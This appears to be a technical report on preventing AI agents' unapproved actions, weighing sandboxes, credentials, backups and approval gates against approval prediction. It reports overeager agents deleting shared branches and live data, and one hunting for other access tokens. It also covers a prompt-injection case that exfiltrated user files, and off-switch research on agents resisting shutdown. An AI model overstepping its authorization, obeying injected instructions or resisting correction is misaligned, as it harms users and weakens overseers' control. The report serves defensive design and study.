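# Environment guards or better model judgment: preventing AI agents' unapproved actions

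## Unapproved actions and the two ways of preventing them

AI agents are programs in which a language model does work for a person by running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending messages. They sometimes do things that the person would have refused, such as deleting data that someone still needed. Engineers try to prevent this by limiting what the agent can reach or destroy, or by making the model a better judge of what its user would approve. The choice matters more as agents gain access. *How we contain Claude across products*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that its agents now routinely have enough access to take down an internal service, an idea its engineers would have immediately rejected a year earlier.

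Engineers long used the word "agent" loosely, but the software developer Simon Willison thinks they have more or less agreed that it means a large language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model receives the user's request and a list of tools, then writes a call to one of them, such as a shell command. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, executes the call and adds the output to the text the model works from. The model then picks its next call, and the loop continues until it finishes the task or meets a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of turns. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a developer has fixed the order of the steps in code. An agent's steps are chosen during the run, so nobody has reviewed them in advance. But the model can only request a command, so the harness can check it before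 carrying it out.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of an unapproved action, adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a version-control system such as Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Local branches are on the programmer's own machine, and remote branches are on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The article objects to the deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

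### What makes an action unapproved

An action is unapproved if the user did not authorize it and would have refused it had the agent asked first. An action can meet one of these conditions without the other. Suppose the agent deletes the remote branches without being told to, and the user doesn't mind because they were all dead. The agent went beyond its instructions, but the deletion was not unapproved in this sense. If the user had instead typed "delete every branch on the server older than a year" and regretted it that evening, the mistake would be the user's, because the agent did what it was told.

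When an agent acts without asking, it can't be sure whether the user "would have refused". AI companies deal with this differently in the rules they write for their models. Under Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, Claude should avoid actions that its principals (Anthropic, the businesses that deploy it, and its users) have prohibited "or would prohibit if asked". It should act on its best guess of their current wishes and check with them if uncertain. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for OpenAI's models, relies more on an agreed scope, which defines the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The assistant may not act outside that scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. If the agreed scope covered only the user's own machine, the branch deletion broke this rule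 even if the user doesn't mind.

Researchers who want to count such actions need a definition they can apply after the event. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, leave out the hypothetical question altogether. Let A be the set of actions that the user's prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. In slightly simplified notation, an action op then counts as overeager when

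op ∉ A and (W(op) ≠ ∅ or R(op) ∩ S ≠ ∅).

Here W(op) is whatever the action changes, R(op) is whatever it reads, and S is a list the researchers draw up before the test of sensitive places, such as login keys and command history. Deleting a remote branch changes the server, so W(op) is not empty, and the result depends only on whether the deletion belongs to A. A includes implicit authorization, so someone has to decide what "clean up old branches" implies, and two careful people could decide differently.

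Qu and colleagues treat unapproved actions as a problem of authorization, separate from capability, because an agent can complete its task and still do damage along the way. After the deletion, the list of branches is tidy, so a benchmark that scored only tidiness would give the agent full marks. An agent that mistyped the command and deleted nothing would fail the same benchmark, even though it did no harm.

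Legality is also separate from approval, and OpenAI has a separate rule for it. Deleting a colleague's branch without approval ordinarily breaks no law. It doesn't necessarily break an access rule either, because the agent acts through the user's account, and the server accepts the command if that account has the right to delete branches. A user can also approve something illegal.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

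Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and the branch deletion could have come from any of them.

- Overeager behavior: the agent has the user's goal right and is working toward it, but goes past what the user authorized. It deletes the remote branches because a tidy server looks like part of the job. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit a login error and began searching through configuration files for other access tokens.
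- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges the blast radius, meaning everything that a single mistaken action can damage. It takes the branches for the user's own when the whole team works on them.
- Prompt injection: an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, perhaps a file in the repository with an order to wipe old branches.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own, and the branches are in the way.

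When Anthropic published the list, it wrote that it did not see misaligned models in practice. It has since become less confident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. It names two alignment faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second looks much like overeagerness with higher stakes, so overeagerness and misalignment are not sharply distinct causes.

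This report focuses on overeager behavior and honest mistakes, because the choice between guards and judgment is most open for these causes. A better estimate of the user's answer could have stopped an overeager or mistaken agent from making the deletion, and so could a server that refuses deletions. Resisting an attacker is a separate problem that knowing the user better only partly solves. A misaligned agent might correctly predict that the user would refuse and go ahead anyway.

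The two causes call for different knowledge, though. An overeager agent misjudges what the user wants, since the user never meant to include the server. A mistaken agent may correctly judge that the user would refuse to destroy colleagues' work, but destroy it anyway because it is wrong about who owns it. Understanding people better would not help that agent, which needs to look up who last worked on each branch. The formula from Qu and colleagues has no term for why the agent acted, so a count based on it does not distinguish the two kinds of deletion.

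### Limiting what the agent can do, or improving what it decides

Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better model judgment makes failures less likely. Environment guards mostly limit the damage, although some also make particular failures impossible.

An environment guard is a safeguard in the systems around the agent that works regardless of what the agent believes. In the branch example, an administrator can give the agent a credential that lets it read the server and add branches but not delete them. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. The harness can run commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, with no network connection, so the agent can reach only the local branches. The team can put a hard gate on the server, a fixed rule outside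 the model that blocks every deletion or holds it until a person confirms. The server can also make nightly backups, which don't prevent the deletion but let the team recover everything except that day's work.

None of these guards depends on what the user meant, so they can also block actions the user wants, such as deleting the remote branches. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

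The other approach is to improve the model's decisions. Approval prediction is a model's estimate of whether the user would approve a given action. It depends on user modeling, the broader ability to infer a user's goals, limits and preferences from what they have said and done. A model that predicts approval well would treat "old" and "clean up" as vague, check whether colleagues had work on the remote branches, and consider that it could not easily restore those branches. It might then delete the stale local branches and ask about the rest. OpenAI gives a similar example in which a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotions. The recommended response is to offer a list before unsubscribing and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them.

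OpenAI considers it impractical for an agent to ask the user to confirm every step, and warns that trivial questions could lead users to confirm whatever appears out of habit. In its account of the thinking behind the *Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details while keeping side effects under control. The agent must therefore judge well enough to pick out the few questions worth asking.

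Some precautions look like guards but depend on the model's judgment. OpenAI also recommends that the assistant back up data before an irreversible step, but an agent that wrongly believes the branches are worthless may not do so. The server's nightly backup runs regardless of what the agent decides. Similarly, a list of permitted tools is a guard if the harness enforces it, but if the list is only written in the prompt, it just influences the model. Anthropic makes the general point that such measures shape what an agent tends to do without changing what it could do.

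### Permission prompts and classifier gates

Judging an action and enforcing a limit are separate jobs, and some safeguards give them to different parties. With a permission prompt, for example, the harness stops before running the delete command and asks the user to allow or refuse it. The limit is enforced outside the model, as with any hard gate, but a person judges the action. The user knows best what they wanted but may know much less about what the command does. Anthropic expects developers to be able to read shell commands, but does not expect this of office workers. Users also become less attentive as they answer many permission prompts, which is called approval fatigue, and the prompt for the branch deletion may come after dozens of others.

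A classifier gate uses a second model in place of the person to judge each proposed action before it runs and block it if necessary. This is still approval prediction, but a different model does it and the result is enforced from outside the agent. Anthropic built such a gate for Claude Code. It decides whether the user authorized an action, which is a narrower question than whether the action relates to the user's goal. For example, deleting remote branches relates to a request to "clean up old branches", but on Anthropic's conservative reading the user has not authorized it.

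The false negative rate of such a gate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Making the gate stricter usually lowers the first rate but raises the second. The agent cannot simply skip the gate, but the gate can misread the user just as the agent can, which is why Anthropic groups classifiers with training and system prompts as model-level defenses.

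| Safeguard | Who or what judges the deletion | What stops it | Does it rest on a model's reading of the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own judgment | The agent | Nothing outside the agent | Yes |
| Permission prompt | The user | The harness | No, but the user has to pay attention |
| Classifier gate | A second model | The harness | Yes |
| Hard gate that blocks all deletions | A rule that someone wrote in advance | The server or the harness | No |
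| Narrow credential or sandbox | Whoever set the permissions | The server or the operating system | No |
| Automatic backup | Nobody | Nothing; the team restores the branches | No |

### Two questions and the evidence for them

In 2025, agents destroyed real data, including more than 1,200 records that an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted. Which of these safeguards held up after those incidents is a separate question from whether a well-guarded environment makes accurate approval prediction less necessary. For example, a credential that cannot delete branches may work every time and still not stop an agent from pushing bad code to them.

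The evidence comes from theory, design documents and case reports, which are useful for different things. Theory can show how the accuracy a model needs changes with the size of the possible loss, but someone has to supply the size of that loss. Design documents explain what a guard blocks when it is configured properly. They are often written by the companies that sell the product, so they should be read with some care, although those companies also know where their own systems failed. Case reports show what happens when people configure guards in a hurry or not at all. They can establish that a failure is possible, and often which safeguard was missing, but they can't give a failure rate because people rarely report the failures that a safeguard prevented, such as a deletion blocked by a read-only credential.

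Experiments provide the best evidence on cause because they can hold the task constant and vary the model or the safeguard. They are difficult to design because researchers have to decide in advance what the user authorized, but cannot just write it into the prompt. If the prompt includes "do not touch the server", the agent only has to follow that instruction, and the test no longer measures whether it could have inferred the limit. Qu and colleagues regard this as a threat to the validity of any such benchmark.

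Records of everyday use show how often events occur, which case reports don't, and they cover ordinary work rather than tasks designed by researchers. But an approval log records only that the user clicked to approve, so a user who approved the branch deletion without reading it leaves the same entry as one who wanted the branches deleted.

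## Theory: how guards change the accuracy that approval prediction needs

Theory can show how accurately an agent needs to predict its user's approval, and how much a guard lowers that requirement. In the earlier branch example, the agent is about to delete old branches from a shared server and isn't sure the user would approve. It can either go ahead or ask.

### When to act and when to ask

Let p be the probability that the user would approve, L the loss if the agent acts and the user would not have approved, and c the cost of asking, which is mostly the user's time. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the cost is c, assuming for now that the user always answers correctly. Acting is better only when

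(1 − p)L < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/L.

The value of the deletion itself drops out, because a user who wants it gets it either way.

Suppose answering takes the user one minute, and redoing colleagues' lost unmerged work would take 10,000 minutes, roughly a month of one person's working time. With c = 1 and L = 10,000, p must exceed 0.9999 for acting to be better than asking. An agent that is 99% sure of approval should still ask, because acting would lose 100 minutes on average to save one.

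Horvitz applied this idea in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted calendar window is less of a nuisance on a larger screen, so the program can open the calendar at a lower probability there, even though its estimates are no more accurate.

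If the agent can also do nothing, there is a second, lower threshold. When the deletion is worth B to a user who wants it, asking beats doing nothing only if pB > c. With B = 20, the agent should do nothing if p is below 0.05, ask if p is between 0.05 and 0.9999, and act if p is higher. It may also be able to change p by looking things up, for example by checking who last worked on each branch. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for an answer before asking a person. In its worked example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for asking is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

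All this assumes that the agent's estimate of p is calibrated, meaning that users approve 90% of the actions to which it assigns 90%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for a language model that can carry out its own decision or pass it to a person. The paper proves that no other threshold has a lower expected loss if the model is calibrated. It also proves that constant overconfidence or underconfidence raises the expected loss, because the model then either acts when it should ask or asks unnecessarily.

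### What a backup changes

Now suppose the server keeps backups, and restoring the branches takes 50 minutes and always works. L falls from 10,000 to 50, and the agent can act once p exceeds 0.98, which allows one wrong deletion in 50 instead of one in 10,000.

The lower requirement is also much easier to check. To be 95% confident that an agent errs less than once in 50 deletions, a team has to see about 150 comparable deletions in a row without an error. To be equally confident that it errs less than once in 10,000, the team has to see about 30,000 in a row, and few teams will ever have that many.

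But backups sometimes fail. If a restore fails 5% of the time, the team spends 50 minutes on every attempt and in 5% of cases loses the 10,000 anyway. The expected loss is 50 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 550, so p must exceed about 0.998, and the highest acceptable error rate falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 550. Faster restores would hardly help, because failed restores account for 500 of the 550. In general, a backup that fails a fraction f of the time cannot reduce the expected loss by more than a factor of 1/f, which is 20 here.

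A team that has never tried a restore doesn't know f. It might think there is a 30% chance that the backup is useless, because the nightly job may have been writing empty files, and a 70% chance that it works perfectly. The expected loss is then 3,050, and p must exceed about 0.9997. If the team instead treats the backup as reliable and lets the agent act at p = 0.98, each such action loses 61 minutes on average to save a one-minute question. A test restore would remove most of this uncertainty. If the backup works, 0.98 is about right, and if the files are empty, the team finds out before it needs them.

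| State of the backup | Expected loss from an unapproved deletion | p must exceed | Average loss if the agent acts at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.9999 | 100 |
| Always works | 50 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Fails 5% of the time | 550 | 0.998 | 5.5 |
| Untested, 30% chance that it is useless | 3,050 | 0.9997 | 30.5 |

Asking costs 1 in every row, so an agent that is 99% sure should act only if the backup always works.

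Even a perfect restore only recovers what is on the server. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists external impact, the consequences that restoration does not reverse, among the ways errors do lasting harm. If the team shipped a release without the deleted code before anyone noticed, restoring the branch does not undo the harm to customers. If that harm adds 200 to the loss, the loss with a perfect backup rises from 50 to 250, and p must exceed 0.996.

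### When the approver misses things

Users don't always answer correctly either. Suppose the user catches only a share d of the actions they would refuse on a careful reading, and waves the rest through. Asking then has an expected loss of c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L, and acting without asking is better when

p > 1 − c/(dL).

A poor approver therefore lowers the threshold, just as a smaller loss would. With d = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.9999 to 0.9998 without a backup, and from 0.98 to 0.96 with a perfect one. If d is below 0.02 and the backup is perfect, asking is never worth a minute of the user's time.

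This weakens the case for asking but doesn't make acting safer. At p = 0.99 and L = 10,000, acting unasked loses 100 on average, asking a perfect approver loses 1, and asking an approver who catches half of the bad actions loses 51. If the deletion is worth only 20 to the user, the agent shouldn't do it even with the second approver's permission. The sensible responses are to leave the branches alone or reduce L.

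Answers can also be vague or wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) includes both possibilities in a formula for a robot that has to diagnose its own failure. In its example, a robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time should ask, because its expected loss is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. At 80% accuracy the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The accuracy above which the robot should act drops from 0.82 to 0.59 to 0.24 as the penalty for asking rises from 1 to 3 to 6. At a penalty of 10, it should never ask.

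The approver's detection rate may depend on how often the agent asks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of requests, after which the detection rate falls by two percentage points with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. The simulation used 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a reviewer who could handle 25 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent for review, and 42% got through when 64% of the actions were sent. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the percentages are weak evidence about real reviewers. But if attention declines at all, each question takes the approver's time and also leaves less attention for later questions.

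### Layers of safeguards

Most teams use several safeguards, but multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that in 1 task out of 100, the agent attempts a deletion that the user would refuse. A classifier gate misses 10% of these attempts, and the backup fails 5% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one permanent loss in 20,000 tasks.

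The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Otherwise, the calculation must use the chance that the backup fails given that the agent has made a bad deletion, which may be far above 5%. Suppose the agent's credential gives it access to both the live data and the backup, as in some of the real deletions of 2025 and 2026, and half of the bad deletions remove both. The backup then fails in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5% of bad deletions, and permanent losses rise to about one in 1,900 tasks. The expected loss from a bad deletion rises from 550 to 5,300, so p must exceed 0.9998, only slightly below the threshold with no backup.

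A test restore on an ordinary day would not reveal this problem, because the backup restores correctly 95% of the time when nobody has just used the shared credential to delete it. To find the problem, the team has to test whether the agent's own credential can delete the backup.

Judgment layers can fail together too. The agent and the classifier gate read the same request, so if "clean up old branches" misleads one model, it may well mislead the other. If the gate misses 60% of the agent's wrong deletions rather than 10%, about one task in 320 ends in a permanent loss with the shared credential. A user who sees only the agent's summary of the command isn't fully independent of the agent either. A credential that cannot delete anything doesn't share this weakness, because it prevents deletion however anyone reads the request.

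### Why an agent would ask at all

A designer can use the threshold to decide when an agent should ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study whether an agent that is trying to serve its user has any reason of its own to ask. In the model, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

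If the human allows exactly the actions that benefit them, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

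Suppose an action in the off-switch game brings B with probability p and a loss of L otherwise. If acting looks better than doing nothing, the robot gains (1 − p)L by waiting, which is the quantity the act-or-ask rule compares with c. In the game, c is zero and the answers are always correct, so any doubt is enough reason to ask.

An agent that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting for approval, and it expects to lose by waiting if there is any chance that the human will wrongly refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where this reasoning is sensible, a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning is dangerous when the agent is certain and wrong. They conclude that designers need to represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident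 one will be ineffective.

The main objection is that the agent has to be uncertain about the right things, and a programming error can prevent that. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a game in which the robot's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. In half of those cases the faulty robot has no reason to obey an order to shut down, so it ignores the order and loses 50, while the most anyone can win is 2. If engineers hard-code obedience to the off switch, the human can expect to gain 0.9, but this also fails if the robot can steer around the switch. Carey argues for a small shutdown module, very close to a hard gate, that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

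*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), written a few months earlier by the group behind the original game, accepts that models of human preferences will contain such errors and suggests ways to make a robot err towards obedience. Designers can include more of the things a person might care about in the robot's model, because a robot whose model lacks a relevant feature obeys less than it should, while one whose model has superfluous features obeys more. The robot can also check whether the person's orders fit its model, and obey if they don't.

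Carey found that this check can have the same fault it is meant to detect. A robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one will watch the person choose the good one, count this as a successful prediction, and later carry out the bad one. The check is therefore not independent of the model's judgment. The measures that Milli and colleagues propose should make errors rarer, but Carey has the better argument where L is very large, because safety still depends on the model assessing itself correctly.

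Neth adds that even a slightly unreliable human can remove the incentive to ask. Suppose the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. On average, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable, so asking becomes the worse option once her answer misleads the assistant more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth argues that even if agents defer in nearly all cases, a single failure to defer can be catastrophic when the action is irreversible, and that people often send misleading signals about what they want.

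It is also unclear how well the model describes current agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that most agents in practice have settled rather than uncertain goals, which would put them outside the theorem. In the original game, the human knows what action the robot proposes and what that action would be worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) instead studies players who know different things, much as an agent may understand a command better than its user does. It finds that more communication never lowers the payoff that the two can expect, but a limited amount can make the AI defer less, so an agent that explains itself better won't necessarily ask for approval more often.

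### Guards that need no judgment

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out principles that require no estimate of p. One is least privilege, the principle behind a credential that cannot delete branches. They value it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. Another is complete mediation, which means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. If the server checks every route, the agent can't get around a ban on deletions by calling the server's web interface instead of Git.

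Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend that a protection mechanism be small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line, which is what Carey wants from a shutdown module. They recommend requiring two separate keys where feasible, so that no single accident can compromise what the keys protect. A backup follows this principle if it needs its own credential rather than a shared one.

They were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. An "always allow" button on a permission prompt carries a similar risk. The user approves deleting one unused branch, and the harness applies that approval to branches the user has never considered.

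The same arithmetic can measure the time lost when such guards block wanted actions. Suppose nobody is available to answer questions, and a user who wanted the deletion needs 5 minutes to do it by hand if it is blocked. Blocking then loses 5p minutes on average, and letting the agent act loses (1 − p)L. Blocking is better when p is below about 0.9995 without a backup, or below about 0.91 with a perfect one. A good backup therefore reduces the need for a strict permission, just as it reduces the need for accurate prediction.

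Least privilege still requires judgment, because someone has to decide in advance what the job needs. This is fairly easy for a payroll program that does the same thing every month, but harder for an agent that chooses its steps during the run. A cautious administrator will sometimes withhold a permission that the agent's task turns out to require. Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

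### The numbers that theory cannot supply

With c fixed at one minute, the formulas can give a threshold of 0.98 or 0.9999, depending on the other inputs. If a team underestimates L by a factor of ten, it will tolerate ten times too many errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that the costs of errors and human review may be uncertain or depend on context. For a deleted branch, L depends on whether anyone still needed the work, which the team may learn only after the deletion.

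The value of p is also hard to determine because experiments usually report an average over many actions, while the rule depends on the probability for the action at hand. An agent that is right 99% of the time might be nearly certain to be right about most deletions and close to guessing about a few. It is safe if it can tell which those few are. The value of d varies with the person and the workload, and people may not notice when it is low. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects.

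The correlation between failures is the hardest to estimate from experience, because joint failures are rare. At one permanent loss in 20,000 tasks, a team that runs 100 tasks a day would wait 200 days on average for the first loss, and would still know little about the rate. But an engineer can find the worst correlations without waiting, by listing everything the agent's credential can delete and checking whether the backups are on the list.

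## Design evidence: what environment guards block, undo and leave open

An engineer who wants to list everything an agent's credential can delete has to know how the guards around the agent work. Most of that information is in product documentation, which is often thin and doesn't show how many people use each setting. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely describe their sandboxes thoroughly enough for anyone to know how far to trust them, but praises Anthropic's account of its own. It also helps to know whether each guard prevents an action, limits the damage or only repairs it afterwards.

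### Separate development and production databases

Software teams usually separate the production system, which serves real users, from a development system where mistakes do no harm. Replit, a platform where people build apps by instructing an agent, introduced this split for its databases after its agent deleted a customer's live data, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

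In Replit's current design, the agent can change an app's development database but not its production database. Replit does this mainly through the connection string, the address and password that a program uses to open a database. The editor, where the agent works, and the published app store this string under the same name, but the editor's string points to the development database and the published app's points to production. The agent can still read live data through a read replica, a copy that accepts no changes and may be a moment out of date.

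Suppose a user asks the agent to tidy up the customer table, and the agent deletes a column it considers unused. The column disappears only from the development database. When the user publishes the app, Replit compares the structure of the development and production databases and flags any change that could remove data. The user can try the new version on a temporary copy of the production database, and Replit changes the real one only after the user approves.

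This prevents the agent from deleting live data directly and prompts the user for permission before structural changes. The prompt is better than most because the user can test the change first, but it still requires the user's attention. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, Replit deletes the column's data.

The published app also needs write access to production, and the agent writes the app's code. If the agent adds a nightly job that deletes inactive customers, the job will delete them from production over a valid connection once the app is published. Replit's comparison would miss this job because it covers tables, columns and similar structures, and the job deletes only rows. A test on the temporary copy might reveal the problem, but only if the user runs the job there.

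The split adds some expense and inconvenience. Replit charges for the production database's computing time and storage, and publishing may briefly interrupt the app. The publishing tool doesn't copy some database objects, such as triggers and stored procedures, so someone may have to add them to production by hand. Production opens in read-only mode for people too, but they can turn on editing. They can also run database commands there, with limited support.

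Ordinary configuration can also undo this separation. Replit's restriction covers only the production database that Replit manages. Some users keep their live data with another provider and store the connection string among the app's secrets, which the agent can read. If that string grants write access, Replit's separation does not protect the data.

A less visible problem affected apps copied under Replit's previous system. The copy kept the original's connection string, so both apps and their published versions could share one database. Replit scheduled these shared databases to shut down on June 8, 2026, the year after it introduced the split. Owners who had to move their data faced a new risk, because the option that copies development data into production overwrites whatever is already there.

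### Sandboxes enforced by the operating system

A sandbox protects the machine on which the agent runs commands. The coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use operating system tools to build one, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The harness starts each shell command in a restricted process, and the restrictions also apply to every program the command starts. By default, these programs can write only to the project folder and a few other places, such as a temporary folder.

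Codex turns network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of allowed hosts. That list is empty by default. The operating system restricts the running process and doesn't rely on the command's text, so the limits also hold when a command does more than its name suggests. For example, if a test script ends by deleting the user's home folder, the deletion fails.

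The sandbox therefore confines damage to the project. The two products treat the old branches differently. Codex makes Git's records read-only, so a sandboxed command can't delete even a local branch. Claude Code protects only a few of the files in those records, so a sandboxed command can delete local branches, and in one of the sandbox's two modes it can do so without a prompt. Codex's restriction also blocks ordinary commits inside the sandbox, because they write to Git's records too.

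The network limits protect the remote branches only until the team adds its Git server to the allowed hosts so that the agent can upload its work. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the host's name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it will let through a request to delete a branch as well as a request to add one.

Anthropic learned this from a flaw in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that if a malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and an attacker's access key, Claude would upload the user's other files to the attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox worked as designed and allowed the upload, because the destination was on its list. Anthropic now treats allowing a host as allowing everything a program can do there, and it has added a proxy that rejects any key except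 the session's own.

A user can also believe that the sandbox is on when it isn't. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. If a required package is missing on Linux, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless someone has configured it to stop instead. Even when the sandbox is on, it covers only shell commands. The built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and local connectors to other services run with the user's full access.

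Exceptions to the sandbox leave further gaps. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try to run it again outside. With manual approval, the user sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. But if the user has already set a rule that always allows the command, the rule also approves the second attempt, and no prompt appears. A person who once allowed a download tool may not realize that the rule also lets the tool run outside the sandbox.

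Codex has a mode that turns off both the sandbox and the approval prompts, and OpenAI advises against using it ordinarily. Some people need it because the sandbox may not work inside a container, a packaged environment that shares the host's operating system. In that case, OpenAI recommends relying on the container for isolation and giving Codex full access inside it. This is reasonable if the container holds little of value, but a malicious project could still send out anything in it, including the user's Codex credentials.

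### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A credential limits what a remote system will do for the agent. The remote system enforces that limit on every command and script that uses the credential, even when the proxy allows the host. If the agent's token for the Git server lets it add branches but not delete them, the server will refuse a deletion request that the proxy passes. Anthropic similarly says that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that can write to production.

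Cowork keeps the user's own credentials in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine where Claude's code runs. The virtual machine gets a token with fewer rights that lasts for one session, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's own login. Cowork can also open a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion, though an agent that can write to a file can presumably still overwrite its contents.

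A token with a narrow scope prevents actions outside that scope. A short token lifetime mainly limits how long a leaked or forgotten token stays dangerous, so it protects less against overeager actions. For example, an agent with permission to delete branches can remove all of them in the first minute of an hour-long session.

OpenAI goes further in the version of Codex that runs on its own servers. Codex makes passwords and keys available to a setup script that installs software, then removes them before the agent starts. This keeps the agent from misusing a key to the production system, but also from using it for work the user wants.

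On a developer's own computer, the usual mistake is to let the agent inherit the developer's credentials. Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including the files where cloud tools store their keys. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to block, so the owner has to name each one. In the earlier case, where an agent searched for other access tokens after a login error, the default settings would not have hidden those tokens.

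Claude Code can also mask a credential. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real key when it forwards a request to an approved host. Masking keeps the key from leaking into logs or to strangers, but it doesn't limit what the key can do. If the real key can delete branches, an agent with the placeholder can delete them too. If a user masks only part of a file and the search pattern matches nothing, the command can still read the real file by default. Masking also breaks some signed requests to Amazon's cloud service, because the proxy can't recompute their signatures.

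### Backups, version control and delayed deletion

Recovery tools repair some of the damage from an unapproved action but don't prevent it. Replit offers several, which differ in what they restore and whether someone has to turn them on.

| Recovery tool | What it restores | Is it on by default? | How far back it goes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint rollback | Code, development database and the agent's memory | Yes | To any checkpoint the agent created | It never touches production |
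| Point-in-time recovery | Production database, to any chosen second | Yes | 7 days by default, up to 28 on some plans | It discards everything written since that second |
| Scheduled backup | Production database, from a daily copy | No, and it needs a paid plan | 7 to 28 days, depending on the plan | There is at most one copy a day |
| Delayed deletion | A whole production database that someone removed | Yes | 7 days | Replit's support staff have to restore it |

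Suppose the nightly job from the earlier example deletes 500 customers at midnight, and the owner notices at five in the afternoon. Restoring production to one minute before midnight brings the customers back, but it also erases 17 hours of new orders. The owner has to choose the time carefully, because after a point-in-time recovery they can go further back but not forward. The recovery doesn't change the app's code, so the job will delete the same customers the next night unless the owner fixes the code and publishes again.

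The theory section treated a restore as a fixed loss of 50 minutes. In a busy database, the loss grows with every hour the error goes unnoticed. After seven days, point-in-time recovery on the default setting can't undo the error. A longer window costs more because Replit charges for the stored history, which grows with the number of changes. To save money, Replit suggests combining a shorter window with daily backups. Users can also turn point-in-time recovery off, and Replit skips daily backups for databases it has archived after 24 hours without use.

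Delayed deletion has an advantage over an ordinary backup that the agent can reach, because recovery goes through Replit's staff and so doesn't depend on the credential that removed the database. It only helps if someone notices the deletion within the seven days.

Version control is the main way to undo an agent's changes to code. Anthropic lets Claude Code in auto mode edit files inside a project without a check by the classifier gate, because people can review those edits in version control. Codex checks at startup whether a folder is under version control. OpenAI recommends letting the agent write there if it is, and read-only access if it isn't. Both products apply the trade described in the theory section, giving the agent more freedom to edit where version control covers its changes.

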